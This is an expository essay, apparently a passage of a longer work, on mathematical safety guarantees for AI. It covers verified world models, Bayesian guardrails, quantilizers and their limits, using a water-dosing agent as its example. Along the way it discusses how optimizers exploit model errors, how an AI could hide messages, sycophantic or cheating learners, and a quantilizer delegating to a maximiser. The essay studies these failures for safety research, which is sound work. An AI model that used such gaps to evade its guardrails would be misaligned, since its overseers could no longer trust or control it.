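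But the agent picks the cheapest plan that passes, not a random one. Most of the unsafe plans that pass use too little chlorine on a kind of day the model gets wrong, so they are cheaper than the safe ones. If all 50 are cheaper than every safe plan, the agent will certainly choose an unsafe one. The agent doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen, and the inspector's figure of 0.01 percent is still correct.

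Searching more candidate plans makes this worse even if the model stays the same. An agent that considers 100 candidates has about a 0.5 percent chance of generating at least one unsafe plan that passes. With 10,000 candidates, the chance is 39 percent, and with a million it is almost 100 percent. So if a model was good enough for one planner, that is only weak evidence that it is good enough for a planner that searches more candidates.

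The effect occurs even when unsafe plans aren't cheaper. If a model scores 1,000 equally good plans with normally distributed random errors, the top plan ranks first only because of its error. Its score is too high by an average of 3.2 standard deviations.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem for specifications as *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system plans well. They also require that a specification can be fully satisfied, so that the system has no reason to push further. In the example, the agent stops trying to make the water safer once the verifier accepts a plan. The pressure on the model comes from the other goal, saving chlorine, which has no such limit.

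With a sound overapproximation, no unsafe plan passes, however long the search runs. This is the best argument for requiring soundness instead of a low error rate. Steve Omohundro, another of the framework's co-authors, has argued that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every vulnerability in a system that lacks a proof of safety. If he is right, they will also find the places where a world model is unsound.

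### The objections of Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such guarantees will not protect anyone against major AI threats in the near term. He first points out that nobody has a proof that a drone can't crash, or that a DNA synthesis machine can't make smallpox, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money even if AI posed no danger.

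The nearest real case Dickson finds is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. The proof didn't cover the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

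He then considers the threats that people worry about most, such as a new virus. Knowing precisely what a virus does to people, he argues, would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its starting state. When researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

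Defenders of the framework reply that Dickson attacks a far more ambitious proposal than the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list, without simulating the human body. But their paper also describes an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. That system's world model covers the relationship between molecular structure and disease, and Dickson's objection applies to it. A cautious verifier could avoid the simulation by rejecting every sequence it couldn't show to be harmless, but this would block a lot of legitimate research.

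Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework took shape, favours using formal tools alongside current practice. He objects that advocates talk about simple, closed systems when they defend the feasibility of guarantees, but about general AI when they explain why guarantees matter. He doesn't believe that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and non-vacuous for the systems that matter, and he wants to see a working demonstration. In the dosing example, this would mean that any range sure to contain the river's true chlorine consumption is too wide to leave a safe dose. That is clearly false for some waterworks, but the equivalent claim is much more plausible for a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

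He also says that monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. This is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate, and a monitor can check for signs that it no longer is.

Ammann has answered both critics. She claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will certainly work or that it deals with every risk from AI. In response to the worry that long-term guarantees are out of reach, she says a developer can verify a system for a short period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. With δ = 10⁻⁴, a guarantee for 100 days holds with probability 99 percent. But the probability that it holds for 100 such periods in a row is again 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Short periods help only if engineers learn something between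 them, for example by correcting the model or noticing that the river has changed.

She also addresses AI systems that might manipulate the people who read their answers. She suggests verifying both that an answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system can then only give that answer or decline to answer, so it can communicate at most one bit of information of its own choosing. For example, if exactly one dose meets the dosing agent's requirements at the lowest cost, the agent can't hide a message to the operators in the decimal places. One critic had asked her how to overapproximate human psychology, and this approach avoids having to model it. But it also restricts the system to questions with a provably unique correct answer, and the same critic asked how much economically valuable work that would leave.

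### Whether every safety method assumes as much

The most general reply to these objections, made in the framework paper, is that every safety strategy rests on beliefs that could be wrong, and that a world model simply makes those beliefs explicit.

Testing relies on the assumption that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. If other drivers behave more aggressively once they are used to such vehicles, that record is no longer a good guide to the vehicle's safety. Writing an assumption down is useful because other people can then dispute it.

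But it doesn't follow that all methods assume equally much. A trial on the real river includes the effects of algae even if nobody thought of them, while a proof about a model of the river includes them only if someone put them in the model. The trial can still miss them if no bloom occurs while it lasts. The two methods fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to use both. Ammann herself says, more carefully, that it isn't immediately clear that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than the alternatives.

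A world model also doesn't make every assumption explicit. An auditor can read what the model contains, but its omissions aren't written down. The designers of the radar system at Thule, for example, left out the moon without ever writing "there is no moon". A black-box simulator at level 1 is even harder to audit, because its assumptions are in millions of numerical weights that nobody can read. The reply works best from level 3 upwards, where experts have audited the model, but even there it depends on whether they notice what is missing.

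Dalrymple and colleagues go further and say that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it. This seems right for absolute promises about outcomes, but comparative promises, which are weaker, are an exception. Without any model of the river, the waterworks can limit how often the dosing agent chooses each dose relative to how often the operators choose it.

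The paper also argues that accurate world models must be possible, because AI systems able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must have them. But such a system needs a model that is right only about the plan it is carrying out, while a verifier needs one that is right about every plan it might approve. For example, someone who wants to poison a town needs to know only that an enormous dose of chlorine is toxic, whereas the waterworks has to know how much chlorine the river will use up each day. Even if an AI system has an excellent model, the model may exist only in a form that no person or proof checker can use.

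### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies the AI's outputs first.

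The programme has since changed course. Its director, Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that AI progressed faster than the planners had expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme redirected £18 million, originally set aside for fine-tuning AI models, to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The stated reasons concern speed and politics, so they don't refute the original technical idea. But cybersecurity is also a field where modelling is comparatively easy, because people designed the software and can read its code.

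The tools are meant for a much wider range of systems. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for models that mix random behaviour with uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to, as in the dosing agent's range for chlorine consumption. One kind of specification she mentions limits the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Unlike the limit on how often the dosing agent chooses each dose, this comparative promise requires a world model, because someone has to estimate the results of doing nothing.

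The verifier has improved fastest. Dickson had predicted that AI would not help much with the models until it was too late. In a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The prediction about proving theorems has come true for software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had worked through 123 open-source libraries and formally proved that their compiled code has certain security properties. The work also exposed bugs that nobody had noticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects.

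Those proofs don't settle the dispute with Dickson, who accepted that verification works for software but had doubts about rivers, bodies and societies. Other recent work also concentrates on computers. A report summarised in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) examines whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure AI runs on. This requires a model of hardware and attackers, but not of everything the AI might do in the outside world.

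As proofs become easier to produce, the remaining assumptions matter more. Ammann expects that as verification expands, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is therefore also funding tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the dosing agent, a useful tool would prompt the engineers to check whether their range of 0.5 to 3.0 still holds when the river fills with algae.

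## Bayesian safety bounds, which hedge across many world models

Engineers who doubt their model of the river can keep several rival models and use the daily records to weight them. The guaranteed safe AI framework permits this, since its world model can be a probability distribution over many models. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a distribution can guarantee. They propose a *guardrail*, a program that estimates the risk of each action an AI system is about to take and blocks the action if the risk is above a threshold.

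Here, a *theory* is a candidate world model that gives a probability for every possible series of observations and a probability that a given action causes harm. The guardrail starts with a prior over theories and updates their weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive.

Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule her, but the true risk can't be higher than the highest risk that any member predicts. The guardrail uses that highest prediction, but ignores theories that the data have made very implausible.

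### Three theories of the river

Suppose that on a warm day the dosing agent proposes 3.3 milligrams per litre, and the guardrail has three theories about the river.

| What consumes the chlorine | Weight | Chance that the dose is unsafe | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary organic matter | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| Organic matter and storm runoff | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Organic matter and algae | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

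The last column adds up to an average risk of about 0.002. This average is the right figure for someone who trusts the weights and faces many such decisions, about one in 480 of which would turn out badly. But it doesn't bound the risk on this particular river. In the worst case, where the algae theory is true, the risk is 0.2, almost 100 times the average.

If none of the three theories is true, neither figure is guaranteed to bound the real risk. Suppose a factory upstream has started to discharge ammonia, which reacts with chlorine, and the real chance that the dose is unsafe is 0.9. The guardrail would still report 0.002 or 0.2, depending on which figure its designers chose.

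### The bound for independent data

The simpler of the two main bounds assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the theories form a list (possibly infinite), that no two make identical predictions about the data, and that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior weight. The true theory's posterior weight then approaches 1 as data accumulate.

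The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, and reports that theory's harm probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations this figure is never below the true risk. Let w\* and h\* be the weight and harm probability of the true theory, and w and h those of the theory the guardrail picks. After enough data, w\* is at least as large as w. The picked theory has the largest product, so

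$$w^* h \ge w h \ge w^* h^*.$$

Dividing by w\* gives h ≥ h\*.

In the table the algae theory has the largest product, so the guardrail reports 0.2. If the algae theory's weight were only 0.0001, its product would be 0.00002, less than the runoff theory's, and the guardrail would report 0.001. If the algae theory were true, that figure would be 200 times too low. The theorem allows this because it applies only once the true theory is the most probable, and it doesn't specify how long that takes.

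The wait depends on how differently the theories predict the data. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds for the true theory by the *relative entropy*. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability the true theory gives to what happens and the probability its rival gives. Suppose the algae theory is true and predicts very fast chlorine consumption on one day in 100, while the ordinary theory predicts it on one day in 1,000. The logarithm of the odds for the algae theory then rises by an average of 0.014 per day. Starting from odds of 90 to 1 against, the theory takes about 320 days to reach even odds. This calculation treats the days as independent, but algal blooms last for weeks, so the real wait could be much longer.

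### The bound for dependent data

When observations depend on one another, the posterior may never settle on the true theory. But the true theory's weight is unlikely to collapse. Let w<sub>j</sub> be the weight of theory j and p<sub>j</sub>(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{1}{w^*_{\text{new}}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(z)}{w^*\, p^*(z)}.$$

Averaging this over the observations that the true theory generates means multiplying by p\*(z) and summing over z. The p\*(z) cancels, each p<sub>j</sub> sums to at most 1, and the result is at most 1/w\*. So the reciprocal of the true theory's weight never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this reciprocal to a share price that offers no expected profit. Such a price has at most a 5 percent chance of ever rising twentyfold, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by waiting for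 the rise. In general, with probability at least 1 − β, the true theory's weight never falls below β times its prior weight.

The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. It reports the highest probability of harm under any theory it kept. If α is less than β times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − β, the reported figure is at least the true risk at every time and for every proposed action.

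Suppose the weights in the river example are the starting weights. The choice of α then determines what the guardrail reports.

| α | Theories kept | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ordinary | 0.000001 |
| 0.05 | Ordinary and runoff | 0.001 |
| 0.0004 | All three | 0.2 |

If the algae theory is true, 95 percent confidence requires an α below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, so only the last row is cautious enough. A weaker version of the bound skips the ranking and divides the largest product of weight and harm probability by 0.0005. Here that gives 4, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

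To choose α, the designers have to know the prior weight of the true theory without knowing which theory is true. With three theories, they can use the smallest weight. With a very large collection, doing so can make the guardrail too cautious. A common prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit in its description. A true theory that takes 100 bits to write down, about as much as twelve characters of text, would start with a weight of roughly 10<sup>−30</sup>, and α would have to be even smaller. At first the guardrail would keep an enormous number of theories, including many under which harmless actions look dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories that wrongly predict harm may remain consistent with any amount of data.

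### When the true theory is missing

Both bounds fail if the true theory has no prior weight, and Bengio and colleagues show that learning can then go badly wrong. Suppose one theory says a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the only other theory says 30 percent, and the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70 percent theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 either way is typical, which gives odds of more than 10<sup>36</sup> to 1 in favour of one false theory over the other. As tossing continues, the odds swing to the opposite extreme and back infinitely often. If heads were the harmful outcome, the guardrail would sometimes give almost all its weight to a 30 percent risk when the real risk was 50 percent.

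With independent data, the weight does at least concentrate on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. But relative entropy measures how well a theory predicts the data as a whole, so a theory can be the closest available because it predicts ordinary days very well, yet still be badly wrong about the rare days when people get hurt.

Some false theories also fit the data exactly as well as the true one for a long time. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one in which the harm signal means that harm has occurred and one in which it means that someone has recorded harm. They make the same predictions until the recording first fails. At the waterworks, a faulty or falsified chlorine sensor would make their predictions differ. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories until then, so it can block a first attempt to tamper with the sensor if the first theory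 counts tampering as harm.

### What caution cost in a simulation

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The average payout of each arm depended on a hidden ten-bit string, with all 1,024 possible strings equally likely at first. The agent preferred arms with higher expected payouts, but any single payout above a set level made the machine explode and ended the game. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

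When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned very little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. For 95 percent confidence in this game, the theorem requires α below 0.00005, where the guardrail is very cautious.

With larger values of α, the reported risk was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50 percent, the reported risk was usually too low. The agent also died often under a guardrail that had access to the hidden string, and so made no errors about risk, when that guardrail allowed any action with a risk of up to 10 percent. If every action carried a 10 percent risk, the agent would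 have a 93 percent chance of dying within 25 turns.

The experiment measures how much caution reduces performance, but only when the main assumption holds, because the true string was always among the 1,024 candidates.

### How learning can confirm a false model

A system's actions partly determine what data it sees, so acting on a false theory can produce evidence for that theory. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study this in *Epistemic Traps*, using a framework from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. An action is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if it is the best choice under the theories that best fit the data the action produces. These theories only have to be the closest to the truth among those the system can represent, so they may be false.

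Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose users approve of honest corrections 90 percent of the time and of agreement 70 percent of the time. The learner's model has one adjustable number, θ. In this model, agreement gets approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so the model can't represent a world where users like both. A learner that always agrees gets 70 percent approval and sets θ to 0.7. It then predicts that honesty would get approval only 30 percent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. A learner that always corrects users sets θ to 0.1 and keeps correcting them, so both habits are stable even though honesty gets more approval.

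If users approve of honesty 40 percent of the time and of agreement 20 percent, neither behaviour can last. A learner that starts out honest sets θ to 0.6 and switches to agreement, then sets θ to 0.2 and switches back. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can last if and only if users approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. For a learner with a correct model, it would be enough for users to approve of honesty more often than agreement.

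They also consider a learner that can cheat. The reward is 10 for honesty, 100 for successful cheating, and −100 for getting caught, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 45 percent. If the real chance is 90 percent but the learner can't represent any chance above 10 percent, its best estimate stays at 10 percent however often it gets caught. It expects an average reward of 80 from cheating but gets −80. A learner that can't represent any chance below 90 percent never cheats, whatever the real chance is.

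Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six families of language models. They showed each model a record of its last ten choices and rewards, without retraining it. The models' behaviour broadly matched the theory, including the switching back and forth when users rarely approved of either choice. In the cheating experiment, though, the researchers created the overconfident and pessimistic learners by writing different instructions. The results therefore show that instructions can outweigh evidence within a conversation, but they are weaker evidence that training leaves models with beliefs that no data can change.

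The theory leads to the criticism that the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework checks a fixed policy against a fixed model, so it doesn't establish how the system will end up behaving if it keeps learning. Xu and colleagues add that a policy can pass the check inside a false model and still be catastrophic. This second criticism is less fair, because the framework separately requires the world model to cover everything relevant to safety. The first criticism holds for any system that keeps updating after verification, though a developer can avoid the problem by freezing the system or checking every update.

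In their own definition, a system is safe only if no unsafe behaviour could persist as it learns, either permanently or as part of a cycle. But working out which behaviours persist generally requires knowing how the real environment responds to each action, which is the same knowledge a world model is supposed to supply. The pessimistic learner is an exception, because it behaves safely in every environment as long as its designers have the payoffs right.

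The Bayesian guardrail can create a milder problem by preventing the tests that would correct it. If the algae theory differs from the others only in its predictions for low doses, and the guardrail blocks low doses because of it, the waterworks never collects the data that could refute the theory, and the town pays for extra chlorine indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions, which would supply some of the missing data.

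### Sets of models and their price

Designers can instead name a set of world models, without assigning them weights, and require the system to be safe under every one. Pufferfish privacy similarly requires protection against every attacker in a set.

A *Markov decision process* is a world model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. In a *robust* Markov decision process, those probabilities can be anything within a given set P(s, a). To minimise the chance of harm, a planner solves

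$$V(s) = \min_a \max_{p \in P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s'),$$

where V(s) is the worst-case chance of harm starting from state s, and is 1 once harm has occurred. The planner picks the action with the lowest risk, assuming that nature then picks the worst probabilities in the set.

The Bayesian bounds need one theory that gives the right probability for everything, but a looser claim, such as "consumption is always between 0.5 and 4.0", can be true of a river that nobody understands. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for cases where the world is too complicated for any of the learner's theories. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe how the river behaves on cold days and leave warm days open. The set can contain the true distribution even if nobody has identified it. The learner updates on evidence and judges each plan by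 its worst case within a hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues similarly want bounds for their guardrail that need only a partial explanation of the data.

The drawback is that an unlikely model counts as much as a likely one. If the dosing agent's range for chlorine consumption has to reach 4.0 instead of 3.0 to allow for algae, the dose rises from 3.3 to about 4.3. That is 30 percent more chlorine every day because of a model with a weight of 1 percent. More chlorine also produces more by-products, so guarding against one harm can increase another that the specification leaves out.

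Robust planning can also guard against worlds that nobody believes in. The standard method assumes the worst model in the set at each step, even if that model changes from step to step, because this makes the calculation manageable. Suppose one theory gives a risk of one in 1,000 on warm days and none on cold days, and another theory gives the reverse. With equal numbers of warm and cold days, either theory implies a risk of about 17 percent over a year. The robust calculation uses the riskier theory each day, which gives about 31 percent. If the true model is outside the set, the robust guarantee no longer holds, and neither does the Bayesian one.

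### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In complex environments, a guardrail would need a neural network to calculate its probabilities, and the network might learn to give false reports. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this danger by describing a system that would estimate the Bayesian posterior for statements in ordinary language, and arguing that training is very unlikely to give it hidden goals. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, presents the argument as a formal safety case in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

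One of the design's two main safeguards is to label the training data to distinguish claims from facts. If a Flat Earth website asserts that the Earth accelerates upward, the data record only that the website made this claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for this labelling but don't supply an algorithm.

The other safeguard is that training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause. Training may penalise a wrong forecast of a water shortage, but it must not favour a predictor because its forecasts led to a better outcome. In the formal version, a training process must treat futures alike if they are symmetrical under the prior. This requirement still allows some steering. In one example, a number drifts randomly left or right from zero, and the predictor's forecasts influence the drift. The symmetry prevents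 a predictor from steering the number toward a target on one side, but not from steering it back to zero.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups predictors into bands according to how far their answers are, overall, from the ideal posterior. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the most by which training can multiply that fraction in any band. Then at every step of training,

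$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \cdot R.$$

The bound holds because the dangerous fraction within each band is at most C times R, so the average over all bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either number in practice, so the safety case depends on their informal reasons for thinking both are small.

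They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrong judgments about each. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this figure only to illustrate scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is a poor guide, because a single flaw could cause every error. If one predictor in 1,000 underestimated the harm of flattery in general, R could be near one in 1,000 however many users there were.

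They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points toward harm. A developer could easily introduce such a signal by accident, for example by releasing whichever version customers liked best in a trial. The requirements forbid choosing a version based on its effects after deployment. Researchers can also search for dangerous predictors within a band. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim.

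The theorem defines danger by the ideal posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the harm that actually occurs. If the training data contain nothing about algal blooms, the ideal posterior may rate a low dose as safe. A predictor that matches it perfectly is then not dangerous by this definition, even if its advice makes the town ill. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem does not cover honest mistakes from lack of data, human misuse, attacks through malicious queries, rigged priors or data sets, or interactions between several predictors.

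They assume that a correct model of the world is among the candidates and has a positive prior weight, because the candidates include programs of any length, which can express every known scientific model. This makes the assumption much more plausible than it is for three theories of a river. But the correct model's weight may still be tiny, since their prior falls exponentially with program length. The assumption affects whether the posterior learns the truth, but the safety theorem doesn't use it, because the theorem only compares predictors with the posterior.

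A further assumption is that the ideal posterior would make a good enough guardrail over a whole deployment. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set amount, but smaller increases can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the log odds by 0.01, the odds of harm would be about 22,000 times higher. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total allowance among the answers, as a data curator divides a privacy budget among queries.

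They also reply to several objections:

- **A capable predictor might try to make the world easier to predict.** They answer that each training run uses a fixed data set, so influencing the world earns it nothing in that run. Later runs may include records of what earlier predictions caused, but only as ordinary evidence.
- **Some forecasts change what they predict.** A forecast of a water shortage can cause one if residents fill their baths. The predictor would estimate the effect of publishing each possible forecast, and separate software would choose among the self-consistent ones by rules that people can inspect.
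- **The network might know things it doesn't report.** The design makes it explain its predictions through explicit statements whose probabilities have to fit together. They concede that this solves only part of the problem, because some of what a network knows may have no expression in words.

The guardrail measures harm against a policy of never answering. This works when not answering is harmless, but Bengio and colleagues note that other settings need a cautious default action. At a waterworks, for example, untreated water goes into the pipes if the guardrail blocks every dose, so the engineers need a fallback they already trust, such as the operators' usual schedule.

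## Quantilizers, which bound harm relative to a trusted baseline

An agent can also draw every decision from the operators' usual schedule, not just use it as a fallback. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed such an agent, the *quantilizer*, in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work.

A quantilizer starts from a *baseline*, a trusted probability distribution over actions. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks one at random from the best fraction q. At q = 1, it imitates the baseline. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser that always takes the highest-ranked action the baseline allows. If the dosing agent's goal is to save chlorine and q is 0.01, it picks at random from the 1 percent of doses that use the least chlorine among those the operators might choose on such a day.

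### A bound for any kind of harm

Let B(a) be the baseline's probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Picking from the best fraction q multiplies the probability of each action in that fraction by 1/q and reduces all the others to zero. (An action on the boundary gets only part of the increase.) So Q(a) is never more than B(a)/q. If h(a) is the expected harm from action a, and is never negative, then

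$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a B(a)\,h(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. The proof assumes nothing about h except that it isn't negative, so h can be the actual harm each dose would do, even if nobody understands the river. The agent may use a world model to rank the doses, but a bad model only makes it worse at saving chlorine and doesn't change the bound.

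If the operators cause a disaster with probability 10⁻⁶ a day, each decision by the dosing agent causes one with probability at most 10⁻⁴. The risk reaches that limit if every disastrous dose is among the cheapest 1 percent, which is quite possible because using too little chlorine saves money.

Quantilizing also limits the damage from searching. The agent that searched a million plans for the cheapest was almost certain to find one of its model's errors. A quantilizer that draws a million doses from the baseline will on average draw one disastrous dose, but it then picks at random among the cheapest 10,000, so the risk of disaster is one in 10,000. Drawing a billion doses would not change that risk.

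Like differential privacy, a quantilizer limits a ratio of probabilities, with 1/q in place of e<sup>ε</sup>. A q of 0.01 corresponds to an ε of ln 100, or about 4.6. But differential privacy limits the ratio in both directions, whereas a quantilizer has only the upper limit, so it can assign zero probability to an action the baseline sometimes takes.

No agent with the same guarantee can achieve its goal better than a quantilizer. If an agent took some action with more than 1/q times its baseline probability, the guarantee would fail if that action were the only harmful one. The agent must therefore keep the probability of each action at or below B(a)/q, and it does best by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

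The limit on the ratio applies to good outcomes too. If people solve a scientific problem in one attempt out of a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer that imitates them will solve it at most once in ten million attempts. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its baseline to the extent that it is more powerful.

### When benefits hide harms

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens if an action's hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose that on 1 percent of days the operators use a very low dose, which does 100 units of hidden damage. On another 1 percent they use a very high dose, which clears microbes from the pipes, a hidden benefit of 100 units. These effects average out to zero, so the operators' habits look harmless. But a 0.01-quantilizer that aims to save chlorine will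 use the low dose every day, doing 100 units of damage a day.

Carey proved that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that this assumption about hidden effects is right for an AI system with a fully general task, because its actions could do enormous good or harm. The waterworks can avoid the problem by promising only to limit the probability of a specific disaster, since a probability can't be negative, but that promise doesn't cover the benefits the town loses.

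Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from the designer's real aim. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned, and a maximiser learned to lean forward and fall over. Quantilizers trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations did better on the real aim than maximisers in all three tasks. They beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and did somewhat worse than it at pinball, the one task where the theorem applied.

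### Linked decisions

The bound covers a single choice, but the dosing agent chooses every day. Suppose microbes in the pipes get out of control only after three consecutive doses from the cheapest 1 percent. If the operators choose independently each day, the chance of three such doses over any three consecutive days is 0.01³, or one in a million. The agent chooses from the cheapest 1 percent every day, so the microbes are certain to get out of control by the third day.

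A quantilizer can raise the probability of each step in a sequence by a factor of 1/q, so by the chain rule, over T decisions

$$Q(a_1, \dots, a_T) \le \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T} B(a_1, \dots, a_T).$$

For a disaster with a baseline probability of one in a million, the bound at q = 0.01 is 0.01 percent for one decision, 1 percent for two linked decisions and 100 percent for three, at which point it guarantees nothing. A milder quantilizer with q = 0.5 reaches that point later, after twenty linked decisions.

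Privacy losses add up in the same way, so three losses of 4.6 make 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. The example also resembles Bob's household, with a harm spread over three decisions instead of a secret spread over ten records. If each day's harm depended only on that day's dose, the risks would merely add, and the chance of a disaster in a year would be at most 3.65 percent.

One remedy is to quantilize whole plans, with the agent picking from the cheapest 1 percent of the year-long plans the operators might follow. Its risk for the year would be at most 100 times theirs, however the days are linked. But this gives up nearly all the savings. If the operators' doses vary independently from day to day and follow a normal distribution, choosing daily lowers the average dose by 2.67 standard deviations, while choosing a yearly plan lowers it by 0.14.

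Treating the factor of 100 as a budget for the whole year, as a data curator treats ε, gives the agent no more freedom. Spread evenly over 365 daily decisions, the budget allows a factor of 1.013 each day, so the agent could only avoid the most expensive 1.25 percent of doses.

With a single decision, a quantilizer could also put another system in charge by building or installing a maximiser, which would serve the quantilizer's goal very well. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under the baseline, but that depends on what the operators ordinarily do. If they often install new control software, installing a maximiser may not be very improbable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents.

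### What the baseline has to be

The factor of 100 holds whatever the operators' own risk is, but the promise of 10⁻⁴ depends on knowing that their daily risk is at most one in a million. Ten years of records without a disaster can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only daily risks above about one in 1,200, which would limit the quantilizer's daily risk to about 8 percent. Establishing a risk of one in a million from records alone would take about three million days without a disaster, or eight years at each of a thousand similar waterworks. This also assumes that the days are independent and that the rivers will behave as they have in the past.

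The baseline must also describe what the operators would do given what they know. Suppose they never use a low dose when they smell algae, but the records don't mention smells. The agent's baseline will then include low doses during a bloom, and the agent might choose one. Because the operators would never do so, the ratio of the agent's probability of choosing that dose to theirs has no limit. The proof fails because it assumes that a given dose is equally harmful whoever chooses it, whereas the operators use low doses only when low doses are safe.

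Both problems make q hard to choose. *Embedded Agency* warns that designers can keep adjusting a quantilizer in ways that seem to improve its performance, while the risk grows until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly.

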